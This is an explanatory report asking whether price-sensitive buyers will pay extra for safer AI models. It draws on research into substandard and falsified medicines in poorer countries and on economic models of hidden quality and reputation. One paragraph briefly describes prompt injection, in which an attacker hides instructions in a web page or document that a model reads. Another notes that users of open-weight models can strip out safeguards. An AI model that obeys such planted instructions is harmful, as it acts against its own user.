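# Will price-sensitive buyers pay for safer AI models?

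## What is a safety premium, and why compare AI models with medicines?

A safety premium is the extra price of a safer product over a less safe one that does the same job equally well. Suppose two factories sell the same course of tablets. One charges $1.00, and the other, which inspectors visit every year, charges $1.20, so the safety premium is 20 cents. Whether a buyer pays it depends on their willingness to pay, which is the most they would give for a product or an improvement in it. A patient who would give only 10 cents for the extra assurance buys the cheaper course.

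Buyers of AI models now face the same kind of choice. A model is a program, trained on large amounts of data, that answers questions, translates, writes software and does other work. Some developers test and safeguard their models more carefully than others, and the cheapest models often cost a small fraction of what the leading ones do. There is little direct evidence on what buyers with little money will pay for this extra care. There is much more evidence on medicines in low- and middle-income countries, where researchers have sent shoppers into pharmacies, tested the tablets in laboratories and compared the results with the prices.

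### Bad medicines, open models and tokens

The World Health Organization (WHO) distinguishes substandard medicines from falsified ones, using terms its member states adopted in 2017. WHO's *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products* defines a substandard medicine as an authorised product that fails its quality standard or specification. Such medicines often come from a legal manufacturer that was careless or cut corners. A falsified medicine deliberately misrepresents its identity, composition or source. WHO's fact sheet *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) reports that at least 1 in 10 medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, and that countries spend an estimated $30.5 billion a year on such products.

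AI models also reach buyers in two forms. Customers can use a closed model only through services its developer controls or licenses. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the trained numbers that turn a request into an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models. Open-weight models have advantages for buyers with little money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, mentions that users can adapt them to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

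Developers can do less about safety after releasing an open-weight model than a closed one. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or being turned against its user. The developer of a closed model can repair a weak safeguard for every customer at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, the developer can no longer see how people use them, users can strip out the safeguards, and a repair reaches only those who install it. Users can also weaken the safeguards unintentionally by retraining the model on harmless data. Some of the paper's authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

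Sellers usually charge for a model's work by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Customers see the text but not the process that produced it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest provider could exploit this by overstating the number of tokens. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four. The customer sees the same word either way, and so cannot detect the overcharge or prove it. The paper demonstrates that providers have an incentive to do this, but does not accuse any company of doing it. A buyer who cannot check the number of tokens billed will probably find it even harder to check the model's safety.

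### What a buyer can find out

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

| Type of good | When the buyer learns the quality | Example in a medicine | Example in an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search good | Before buying | The number of tablets in the pack | The listed price per token |
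| Experience good | Only by using it | Whether a painkiller eases a headache | Whether the software it writes runs |
| Credence good | Often not even after use | Whether an antibiotic holds its full dose | Whether it would withstand a skilled attacker |

One product can belong to all three types, depending on which quality the buyer cares about. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses of "credence good" in the literature. In the narrower sense, the customer does not know what he needs, as with a car repair, but can see afterwards whether the car runs. In the broader sense, he knows what he wants but cannot check with reasonable effort or expense whether he got it. Organic food is the usual example. The safety of a medicine or a model mostly fits the broader sense.

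Medicine buyers often can't tell by looking whether a drug is bad. For *Does Price Reveal Poor-Quality Drugs?* (2011), Bate, Jin and Mathur had covert shoppers buy 899 samples of eight drug types from pharmacies in 17 countries. Fifteen percent failed at least one test, but only 3% failed a visual inspection, so even a trained inspector would have missed about four in five of the bad samples by looking. Taking a drug doesn't reliably reveal its quality either, because drugs work better in some people than in others, and a genuine one may not work for a patient who ignores the instructions.

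### How hidden quality can empty a market

The standard account of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Sellers know how good their cars are but buyers do not, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality falls, buyers notice and offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

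In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality between 0 and 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. At any other price, the average car on offer is also worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

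Akerlof concluded that the loss from a cheat includes both the money he takes from his victim and the honest trade he drives away. This bears directly on poor countries, where Akerlof thought quality varied most. He expected guarantees, brand names and licensing to develop in response, and reputation can support a premium under the right conditions. Competition alone may do little to help. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that competition between sellers lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers had a duty to supply good enough quality.

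Real medicine markets don't collapse the way Akerlof's used-car market does. For *Counterfeit or Substandard?* (2012), Bate, Jin and Mathur tested 1,437 samples of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin from 18 countries, and about 90% passed. Tablets with none of the right ingredient cost almost as much as the genuine product they imitated, much as Akerlof's lemons sell for the same price as good cars. Tablets with some of the ingredient, but too little, sold for about 30% less than comparable generics. That lower price gives some warning, so some buyers may suspect what they are getting.

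The closest test for AI is an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). It gave 330 people three tasks: spotting skin cancer in photographs, deciding on loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, about 15%. Participants who saw no information on quality used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and learned little from experience. A badge showing measured accuracy helped participants choose better, even though a third of the lemons had a good badge.

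Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of the goods on sale and bid accordingly. The participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment did not know it, and buyers who misjudge how many lemons there are will not punish the people selling them. The experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market, because it held prices fixed.

### Three things called AI safety

"AI safety" can mean a model's reliability for its user, protection of the user's data and systems, or prevention of harm to other people. A self-interested buyer has different reasons to pay for each.

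Reliability means that the model does not invent facts, write faulty code or give misleading advice. Users bear much of the damage from such failures, so they have reason to pay to avoid them. But the safety premium is hard to measure, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also does its job better. Some of the extra price of a leading model is therefore an ordinary payment for quality.

Protection of data and systems covers leaks and attacks that make a model act against its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, which show the success rate of these attacks falling but still fairly high. Buyers have reason to pay for this protection too, but only to avoid their own share of the loss, and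 when a clinic's records leak, the patients suffer most. A cheaper product doesn't always give worse protection, since a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need to send its records to an outside company.

A model prevents harm to others when, for instance, it refuses to help a criminal write malware or a novice work on a biological weapon. A criminal would pay for a model without such refusals. Because the victims are neither buyer nor seller, even a law-abiding buyer who considers only his own interests has no reason to pay for the refusals unless a court, an insurer or an employer makes him bear some of the consequences of the harm.

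Medicines can also harm third parties. A tablet with too little antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria, which infect people who never bought the tablet. Bate and colleagues note that a weak antibiotic can therefore do more damage, to the patient and to everyone else, than a fake with no antibiotic.

### What the buyer's rule implies

A short formula gives the most that a self-interested buyer will pay for a safer product:

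**maximum premium = t × s × (difference in the probability of harm) × loss**

Here *t* is the chance that the claimed difference in safety is real, and *s* is the share of the loss that the buyer bears. Suppose a small firm is choosing between two models. The less safe model has a 2% chance of a harmful failure each year, the safer one has a 0.5% chance, and a failure costs $10,000. The safer model therefore reduces the expected loss by $150 a year, and a firm that bears the whole loss and fully believes the claim will pay up to that much extra for it. If half the loss falls on the firm's customers (*s* = 0.5), the figure drops to $75. If the firm also gives the claim only a 40% chance of being true (*t* = 0.4), it drops to $30. For a firm that uses 100 million tokens a year, that is 30 cents per million tokens.

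If the safer model costs $100 more a year, the firm will refuse it, even though the model would save the firm and its customers $150 between them if the safety claim is true. Convincing tests would raise *t* to 1 and the firm's limit to $75. A law that made the firm bear the whole loss would instead raise *s* to 1 and the limit to $60. Neither is enough alone, but the firm would buy the model if it had both. If the harm fell entirely on strangers, *s* would be zero, and even convincing tests would not increase what the firm would pay.

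The formula assumes a buyer who values gains and losses at their average, as does the model of Erlei and colleagues. People who fear a ruinous loss will pay more than the average loss to avoid it, which is why they buy insurance. Poverty often reduces what people will pay. A trader who does not have $30 today cannot spend it on next year's safety, and one who owns only $1,000 cannot lose $10,000 of his own money, even if his customers lose that much.

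### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The strongest reason to compare AI models with medicines is that buyers of both have trouble seeing the quality of what they buy. This leaves room for fraud. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite work on auditing providers that may run a cheaper model than the one they charge for, which is much like selling a falsified medicine. Both markets also have large price gaps and weak oversight. WHO lists weak regulators among the causes of bad medicines, along with high prices that send patients to informal sellers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few governments beginning to write parts of it into law. Many countries therefore still lack rules to protect AI buyers, whereas the problem for patients may be that existing rules aren't enforced.

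The comparison is weaker on the cost of production. Every properly made tablet needs its full dose of the active ingredient, so a very low price is a reason for suspicion. Software costs almost nothing to copy. A developer pays for safety mainly once, during training and testing, and can spread that cost over any number of users, although filters and monitoring add some cost to each request. A cheap model may therefore be cheap for reasons unrelated to safety. Unaltered copies of a model also don't vary as batches of tablets do, so one good test could in principle cover every copy, but any flaw is also present in every copy.

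Medicines also change more slowly than AI models. Bayer patented ciprofloxacin in 1983, and a laboratory can still test it against a known standard. Developers release and revise models from month to month, so a careful safety assessment may describe a product that most buyers have already stopped using.

A model also has many more uses than a medicine. Ciprofloxacin treats bacterial infections at a stated dose, and a tablet fails the field test Bate and colleagues used if it has less than 80% of the correct ingredient. No such threshold exists for a model that one customer uses to draft letters and another uses to advise patients. Those customers face different probabilities of harm and losses of different sizes, so they have reason to pay different premiums.

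## Do buyers in poorer countries pay more for better medicines, and can they tell which are better?

A patient will pay extra for a better medicine only if she values the higher quality and believes the medicine has it. Researchers have studied both conditions in Africa and Asia by asking people what they would pay for verified quality, offering them health products for real money, and testing in laboratories whether more expensive tablets were better. People say they would pay somewhat more for quality, but they often pay very little when the money is real. Cheaper medicines tend to be worse in some markets, but price is unrelated to quality in others.

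### What people say they would pay

Merkel, Yaya Bocoum and Hartwig (2025), in *Pricing Certainty*, ran a randomised online survey experiment in Nigeria, where substandard and falsified antibiotics are common. They described a programme to improve drug quality and traced how people would trade off price against verified quality. Economists draw such a trade-off as an indifference curve, which joins combinations that a person likes equally well. If a woman is as happy to pay $1.00 for an antibiotic with a 70% chance of being good as $1.15 for one with a 90% chance, both combinations lie on the same curve, and the extra 20 percentage points are worth 15 cents to her.

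The Nigerian respondents put substantial value on verifiable quality and, on average, accepted modest price increases to get it. They also thought the programme was more likely to succeed at a higher price, even when the stated quality was the same. Merkel and colleagues take this as a sign that Nigerians use price as a rough guide to quality. It also suggests that respondents did not fully trust the stated quality, since a buyer who did would learn nothing more about quality from the price. In the buyer's formula, their *t* (the chance that the claimed difference is real) was below 1, and a higher price raised it.

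In the same experiment in Kenya, people also valued quality, but their answers responded only weakly to price. This is poor evidence that they would pay a lot for quality. An indifference curve measures the value of extra quality divided by the dislike of paying an extra dollar, and when that dislike is close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous and stops meaning much. Some Kenyans may have ignored the price because it was hypothetical. For others, a dislike of paying more and a belief that expensive drugs are better may have cancelled out. Merkel and colleagues conclude that Nigeria could perhaps finance quality assurance partly through higher prices, if buyers can see and believe the improvement, but that the same policy may not work in Kenya.

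The programme was hypothetical in both countries, so respondents could say they would pay more without spending anything. The survey was also online, so it left out people without internet access, who are likely to be poorer than those who answered. The Nigerian result is good evidence that people care about verified quality, but weak evidence of how much they would pay at a pharmacy.

### What people pay when the money is real

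Asking customers to name the most they would pay doesn't work well even with real money, because a customer who expects to pay what she names will name less than the product is worth to her. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method removes this reason to answer low, since her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays. After she answers, the researcher draws a price at random. If that price is no higher than her answer, she buys the product at the drawn price; otherwise she can't buy it.

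Suppose a pair of glasses is worth $4 to her. If she bids $6 and the draw is $5, she pays $5 for something worth $4. If she bids $2 and the draw is $3, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. Bidding $4 avoids both mistakes whatever the draw, so an honest bid is her best strategy, as long as she understands the rules and trusts the draw.

*All Eyes on the Price* (2022) describes an experiment that used a variant of this method to offer eyeglasses to adults in rural Burkina Faso. On average, they were willing to pay only about 20% of the market price. To test whether people bid low because they had no cash that day, the researchers let some participants pay later. This made no difference to the bids, so a shortage of ready cash does not explain them. A lack of information explains only a little, since a video about the glasses raised bids by 16%, which would take the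 average from 20% to about 23% of the market price. The experiment does not rule out poverty as the reason, because paying later helps only people who expect to have money later. A family that will be just as poor next month must give up something else to buy the glasses, whenever it pays.

Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found a similar reluctance in Kenya when they varied the price at which prenatal clinics offered insecticide-treated bed nets to pregnant women (*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, 2010). Uptake fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 cents. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who paid, although some health planners had argued for charging because they thought free products go to waste. The eyeglasses experiment likewise found no evidence that a higher price selects the people who will use the product most, or that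 paying makes people use it more.

Both experiments measured what people would pay for a whole product, not how much extra they would pay for a safer version. Buyers can also judge the quality of glasses as soon as they put them on. People who offer a fifth of the market price for a benefit they notice immediately are unlikely to pay much for an invisible reduction in risk. But the parents of a sick child may pay far more for a cure than a healthy person pays for prevention, so neither experiment shows how much people would pay for antibiotics.

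### Why a high price might mean good quality

If expensive medicines were reliably better, buyers could judge quality by price, without laboratory tests. Bate and colleagues use a 1983 model by the economist Asher Wolinsky to explain how this could happen. In the model, only the manufacturer knows how good a drug is, but some buyers notice signs of poor quality, such as bad packaging, and don't buy. The price of a good drug must then be high enough that cheating would lose the manufacturer more from those missed sales than it would save on ingredients.

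The price at which honesty is profitable depends on how many buyers can spot weak medicine. As a simplified example, suppose a full-strength course costs $1.00 to make, a weak one costs $0.70, and one buyer in ten can spot a weak one. With 100 customers, an honest manufacturer earns 100 × (price − $1.00), while a cheat keeps 90 customers and earns 90 × (price − $0.70). The honest manufacturer earns at least as much only if the price is $3.70 or more. If three buyers in ten can spot a weak course, a price of $1.70 is enough. Honest manufacturers therefore need the biggest mark-up where buyers are worst at judging medicine, which is often where people can least afford it.

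The model predicts a larger price gap between good and bad drugs where buyers know less. Bate and colleagues used adult literacy as a rough measure of what buyers know, since people who can read can at least check a label. Where literacy was low, drugs that failed their tests cost 25% to 28% less than drugs that passed, compared with 12% to 16% less where literacy was high. This fits the model, but literacy is correlated with income and many other things that could affect prices.

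### How well price predicts quality in practice

Bate and colleagues tested 899 drug samples from 17 countries and found that those that failed were 13.6% to 18.7% cheaper than those that passed, after adjusting for drug type and for city or pharmacy. The difference was $0.59 to $0.80 per course of treatment. But the prices of good and bad drugs overlapped heavily. The researchers estimated that a drug priced 37% below average had a 25.7% chance of failing, compared with 14.1% for the whole sample. A drug priced 36% above average, more than twice the price of the cheaper one, still had a 6.3% chance of failing.

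Some buyers probably suspect that a cheap medicine is worse and buy it anyway. Bate and colleagues suggest several reasons. A very poor family may decide a drug that might work is better than none. Others believe that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one but takes longer. Sixty cents is also a lot of money to many patients. At the time of the study, more than 40% of people in India lived on less than a dollar a day. For such buyers, a ban on weak drugs could do harm as well as good, because it might leave them with no treatment.

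Price is even less useful for spotting outright fakes. In the ciprofloxacin study by Bate and colleagues, only the substandard tablets were clearly cheaper. A low price can therefore suggest that a manufacturer skimped on quality, but it does little to help buyers detect fakes when criminals copy the price as well as the packaging.

*Is price associated with the quality of medicines?* (Montás, Anyakora and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a far stronger link. In November 2022, mystery shoppers visited more than 1,200 pharmacies in and around six Nigerian cities and asked for one of twenty branded medicines at each. A laboratory tested 246 of the purchases, and 62 (25%) failed because they contained less than 90% or more than 110% of the stated amount of the ingredient. According to the paper, a 1% higher price goes with a 16.7 percentage point higher chance of passing.

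That can't be right, because a 6% price increase would then turn a medicine that was certain to fail into one that was certain to pass. The paper's estimate of 0.167 applies to the natural logarithm of the price, which rises by only about 0.01 when the price rises by 1%. A 1% price increase therefore raises the chance of passing by about 0.17 percentage points, a hundredth of the figure in the paper. Doubling the price adds 0.69 to the logarithm and about 11.6 percentage points to the chance of passing.

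With the units corrected, the Nigerian result is much like the earlier one. Switching from a drug that costs 37% less than average to one that costs 36% more would raise the chance of passing by about 13 percentage points in Nigeria, compared with about 19 in the study of 17 countries. Failed samples in Nigeria were also roughly a fifth cheaper than those that passed.

Montás and colleagues also write in the Nigerian paper that 51.6% of the samples in the cheapest price band failed, as did 33.9% of those in the most expensive one. These percentages match 32 and 21 of the 62 failures exactly, so they are almost certainly shares of the failed samples, not failure rates. If so, about half of the failed samples came from the cheapest band and a third from the most expensive.

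Part of the reason is that expensive types of drug failed more often. Drugs for high blood pressure had the highest average price, and 22 of the 31 samples failed. Among painkillers, the cheapest type, 19 of 110 failed. A buyer can learn something by comparing the prices of two brands of the same drug, but would be wrong to assume that expensive types of drug are safer than cheap ones. These failures also cast doubt on the paper's claim that price alone separates good samples from bad with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With so many failures at high prices, the model behind that score probably also included the type of drug.

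### Where cheap medicines are as good as expensive ones

Gabel, Martus and Heide (2024), in *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers*, tested 711 samples from Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. They measured how much active ingredient each sample contained and, for most samples, whether it dissolved properly, since the body can't absorb a tablet that doesn't. They also grouped the samples by origin. Some were originator brands, sold by the companies that first brought the drug to market. The rest were mostly generics, cheaper equivalents that other companies sell once the patent expires. Large international purchasers trust the regulators of certain countries, including the United States, Japan and those in the European Union, to vet medicines strictly, so the researchers separated generics made in those countries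 from generics made elsewhere, mainly in India, China and Nigeria.

All 71 samples of originator brands, generics from strictly regulated countries and a single WHO-approved product passed, while 21.1% of the 626 generics from other countries were substandard. But the first group cost about 2.8 times as much. If a course costs $1.00 in the cheaper group, a buyer pays $1.80 more to avoid a 21.1% chance of a substandard medicine. By the buyer's formula, a patient who fully trusts the better product and bears the whole loss should pay this only if a substandard course would cost her more than about $8.50. Two-thirds of the substandard samples missed the standard only moderately, so for many illnesses the loss may be smaller than that.

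Among generics from less strictly regulated countries, which are the medicines most people can afford, higher prices did not mean better quality. Substandard samples cost as much as good ones in Nigeria, and slightly more in the other two countries.

Some of the good manufacturers were cheaper than average. WHO's prequalification programme vets medicines for international purchasers. As part of it, WHO inspects factories and publishes reports on those that meet its standards. Twelve manufacturers in the cheaper group had such a report. 7.3% of their samples were substandard, compared with 23.2% for the other manufacturers, and their median price was 33% lower. One Indian company had one substandard sample out of 30 and charged about 30% less than the typical price. Buyers who knew about these manufacturers could have had better quality without paying more.

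The comparison doesn't prove that inspection improves quality at no cost. Each report covers one factory, not everything a company makes, and companies that apply for inspection may already be more careful. Nearly all the samples from inspected manufacturers came from Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the Indian company's 30 samples, 29 came from government and church health facilities, which may pay less because they buy in bulk.

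In Indonesia, even the cheapest medicines tested were good. The 2023 paper *Variation in Price of Cardiovascular and Diabetes Medicine in Indonesia* reports tests on 204 samples of five common drugs from East Java. All the samples, including those that public clinics gave away, had the right amount of active ingredient and dissolved properly. Yet the median sample cost about five times as much as the cheapest equivalent, and a few brands cost more than 100 times as much. Many companies sold the same drug both under a brand name and as an unbranded generic, and some charged up to 20 times more for the branded version. The researchers believe that wealthier patients who buy the brands help protect quality for everyone else, because the profits make it easier for companies to sell the unbranded versions cheaply.

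Indonesian patients pay more for what they think is better medicine, but the tests found no difference in quality. One pharmacist told the researchers that patients insist on a particular manufacturer's generic even though the contents are the same. A doctor described offering patients a branded drug when a cheap one seemed not to work, without knowing whether the cheap one was weaker. The researchers did not test for impurities or for variation between tablets, so the brands could still be better in those ways.

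### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Samples | Share that failed | Price of failed samples compared with those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bate and colleagues, eight drug types | 899 from 17 countries | 15% | 13.6% to 18.7% lower |
| Bate and colleagues, ciprofloxacin | 1,437 from 18 countries | 10% | Substandard: about 30% lower; no active ingredient: about the same |
| Montás and colleagues | 246 from Nigeria | 25% | About a fifth lower |
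| Gabel and colleagues, generics from less strictly regulated countries | 626 from three African countries | 21% | The same or slightly higher |
| *Variation in Price of Cardiovascular and Diabetes Medicine in Indonesia* | 204 from East Java | 0% | No failures to compare |

The Indonesian result is the easiest to explain, because price can't predict which samples fail if every sample passes. The study shows that cheap medicines can be good, but not whether a low price would be a useful warning in a market with bad ones.

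Gabel and colleagues argue that their result does not conflict with that of Bate and colleagues, whose samples included originator brands. These brands cost more and rarely fail, so they create a link between price and quality even if there is none among ordinary generics. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the 17-country study accounted for whether a drug was an originator brand and still found that failed drugs were cheaper.

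The tests also differed. Bate and colleagues' field test for ciprofloxacin had an 80% threshold, so it caught mostly serious failures. Gabel and colleagues' laboratory method also caught smaller shortfalls. These save a manufacturer less money and may come from poor storage after the tablets leave the factory, so there is less reason to expect them to come with a low price. But when Gabel and colleagues compared prices with the exact amount of ingredient in each sample, higher prices did not go with larger amounts.

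Where the researchers shopped may also matter. In both studies, Bate and colleagues bought only from regular pharmacies in middle-income areas. Gabel and colleagues also bought from church and government clinics, informal sellers and wholesalers. In Cameroon, private pharmacies had the highest prices and the smallest share of bad medicines, while informal sellers had the largest share. But a clinic with a good purchasing office can sell a sound medicine cheaply. Mixing these sellers could hide a link between price and quality that exists among pharmacies competing for the same customers.

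The relationship between price and quality also varies from drug to drug within a single country. *A Cross-Sectional Investigation of the Quality of Selected Medicines for Noncommunicable Diseases*, a study of private drug outlets in Cambodia, found that good samples of the stomach drug cimetidine cost more than bad ones, but bad samples of one strength of the diabetes drug glibenclamide cost more than good ones. In *Substandard and Falsified Medicines in Myanmar*, failed samples of one product cost almost twice as much as those that passed. A patient could use price to judge her medicine's quality only if she knew which pattern applied to it.

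Government efforts to make medicines cheaper can make price an even weaker signal of quality. Bate and colleagues point out that good generics and bad copies sell at similar prices, so each good cheap drug gives buyers more reason to trust other cheap drugs, which attracts sellers of bad copies. They conclude that countries promoting generics, which many patients need, should also test medicines more often and publish the results.

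### What else buyers can go by

The type of shop is a better guide to a medicine's quality than the price. In the ciprofloxacin study, Bate and colleagues found that 98% of samples from chain pharmacies passed, compared with 79.9% from independent ones. A chain buys in large quantities and has a reputation to protect across all its shops. Customers can easily recognise a chain, though it charges more. They can also learn a little from a shop's appearance. The covert shoppers in the 17-country study rated each pharmacy as good or poor, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the test results (0.14 to 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match).

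Registration with a regulator is also a good sign of quality, but patients have trouble using it. Of the ciprofloxacin products registered with the local authority, 93.5% passed, compared with 69.8% of unregistered ones. The pass rate was 98.5% for products approved by WHO or a strict Western regulator. But few patients know which products are registered, and a counterfeiter can print a false registration number on a box. Counterfeiters also seem to prefer to copy registered products, probably because people trust them more. In Lagos, a covert shopper bought a fake of a well-known Indian brand of ciprofloxacin that contained talcum powder and glass. The front of the box was almost identical to the real one. The back lacked a hologram, but neither the shopper nor the pharmacist knew there should have been one.

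The stated country of manufacture can also mislead. Gabel and colleagues found two medicines labelled with the name of a supposedly French company and an address in the Caribbean, and traced the company to Hangzhou, China. Both medicines passed the tests, but a patient who had paid extra for a French product would not have received one. Laboratory tests don't catch every fraud, either. Of the 14 falsified medicines in the study, seven met the chemical standard, and the researchers identified them only by contacting the stated manufacturers or examining the packaging. Five of those had false expiry dates.

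In Nigeria, Montás and colleagues compared medicines' test results with details that a careful customer might notice. Medicines were more likely to pass if they had a visible expiry date or came from a shop that arranged its stock by brand. But they were also more likely to pass if they stood in direct sunlight, and less likely if the package gave a storage temperature. The researchers suggest that some labels and displays only give the appearance of good practice. Chance may better explain some of these results, because only about 18 of the 246 samples stood in direct sunlight and only about 18 lacked a visible expiry date.

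In *Self-medication under uncertainty*, Hartwig, Koala and colleagues (2027) tested antibiotics on sale in Burkina Faso and found that one in three was substandard or falsified. Like Akerlof's used-car buyers, people were broadly aware that bad drugs were common but struggled to identify them from clues such as price or packaging.

### What happens when buyers can trust the medicine

The research in Burkina Faso also tested how people respond when they can be more confident of a drug's quality. *Self-medication under Uncertainty* (Hartwig, 2023), a public registry entry written while the study was under way, describes a plan to interview 400 randomly chosen households in Ouagadougou, the capital, and run three experiments. In the first, participants would estimate the chance of buying a bad antibiotic. In the second, they would try to pick out bad antibiotics, with varying information about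 the seller, price and country of manufacture. In the third, they would decide over five rounds whether to treat themselves, while the researchers varied the risk of disease and the chance that the medicine was bad.

Hartwig and colleagues found that people became more willing to treat themselves as the quality of the drug became more certain. This makes sense for the individual, because an antibiotic is a better substitute for seeing a doctor when it is more likely to work. But people who treat themselves often take antibiotics they don't need, and each unnecessary course gives bacteria another chance to become resistant. The researchers warn that improving drug quality could therefore increase the misuse of antibiotics.

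The participants made choices in an experiment rather than buying drugs at a pharmacy, and the experiment did not measure antibiotic resistance. Weak antibiotics also breed resistant bacteria, so replacing them with good ones would reduce resistance, while extra use would increase it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily people can buy antibiotics without a prescription.

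## Does quality survive when a cheaper seller enters?

A careful manufacturer has higher costs than a careless one, and buyers often can't tell their products apart. When a cheaper seller arrives, the careful manufacturer may lose its customers or cut corners to match the new price. Around 1980, economists worked out how high a price has to be to keep a seller honest, which depends heavily on how often cheating is discovered. Later field studies of medicine markets in Uganda and India found that quality can rise when a cheaper seller enters, but in both places the newcomer's medicine was good.

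### The price that keeps a seller honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that firms keep promises about quality, even when no court would enforce them, because they want customers to come back. Cheating saves a firm money now but loses it future sales, so the firm stays honest only if those sales are worth more to it than the saving. If the price only covers the cost of producing good quality, an honest firm makes no profit on its customers and loses nothing when they leave. The price must therefore be higher than that cost to keep the firm honest. Klein and Leffler credit a similar idea to Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals that customers entrust to them.

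Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price that each level of quality must sell for. In a simplified version, a good course of tablets costs *cH* to make and a bad one costs *cL*, and each customer buys one course a year at a price *p*. A seller who passes off bad tablets as good for a year saves *cH − cL* on each course. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that customers find out that year, in which case they never return.

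The seller then loses a profit of *p − cH* every year from the next year on. At an interest rate *r*, that stream of profits is worth *(p − cH)/r* today, just as $10 a year forever is worth $100 at 10% interest. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

**d × (p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL**

Rearranging this gives the lowest price at which the seller stays honest:

**p = cH + (r/d) × (cH − cL)**

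The second term is the reputation premium, the mark-up that gives an honest seller something to lose. Suppose good quality costs $1.00, bad quality costs $0.60 and the interest rate is 10% a year.

| Detection probability per year | Lowest honest price | Reputation premium | Price gap with an openly bad product at $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.04 | $0.04 | $0.44 |
| 0.1 | $1.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
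| 0.02 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.40 |

In the middle row, an honest seller makes 40 cents a year on each customer, a stream of profit worth $4.00 today. A one-in-ten chance of losing that $4.00 costs the seller 40 cents on average, the same amount cheating would save.

Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers often can't judge even after purchase, which means a low *d*. Slow discovery also raises the lowest honest price, but by less. If all cheating were discovered, but only after ten years, that price would be $1.64 in the example. More frequent purchases lower it. With a 2% chance of detection per purchase, the lowest honest price would be $1.16 if customers bought monthly, compared with $3.00 if they bought yearly, because the monthly interest rate is much lower.

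### Competing with a worse product

A rival who openly sells bad tablets doesn't need a reputation premium, because nobody has to trust him. Competition pushes his price down to his cost of $0.60. The honest seller keeps only customers who will pay at least 44 cents more for good tablets if detection is certain, 80 cents more if it happens one year in ten, and $2.40 more if it happens one year in fifty. In that last case, a patient who would pay $1.50 extra for good tablets ends up with bad ones, even though good tablets cost only 40 cents more to make.

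When cheating sellers are rarely caught, buyers are probably also willing to pay less, because they seldom hear of such cases and so have little evidence for judging a seller's claims.

A rival who promises the same quality for less is a bigger threat. Suppose an honest firm charges $1.40 in a market where cheats have a one-in-ten chance of detection, and a newcomer offers tablets he claims are the same for $1.10. Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model know what tablets cost to make, so they would realise that no seller has a reason to stay honest at $1.10 and would refuse to buy. Real patients rarely know the production cost. If they switch, the honest firm has to match the new price, and its profit falls to 10 cents a customer. Cheating then saves 40 cents at an expected cost of only 10 cents, so the firm has a reason to cheat too. A price war can therefore ruin quality even if every firm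 was honest at the start.

In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to earn the reputation premium by selling good tablets at the price of bad ones until buyers have seen their quality. When detection is certain, the firm loses 40 cents a customer in the first year and then earns 4 cents a year, which is worth 40 cents today. The profit that honest sellers make on every course therefore only repays what they spent on building their name, so it doesn't attract new firms and isn't a sign of monopoly.

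Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete for these profits by spending money they can't recover, for example on signs and advertising. An advertisement can reassure buyers even if it contains no facts about the product, because it shows that the firm has spent money on its name that it would lose by cheating. A small village shop with a plain counter would lose much less if it cheated.

### What has to be true for this to work

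A reputation premium keeps a seller honest only if customers can tell who sold them the product. A counterfeiter uses another company's name, so most of the reputational damage from his bad tablets falls on that company, and no premium will make him honest. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced firm can't return to the same industry under a new name. If it can, it loses only the cost of starting again when it cheats.

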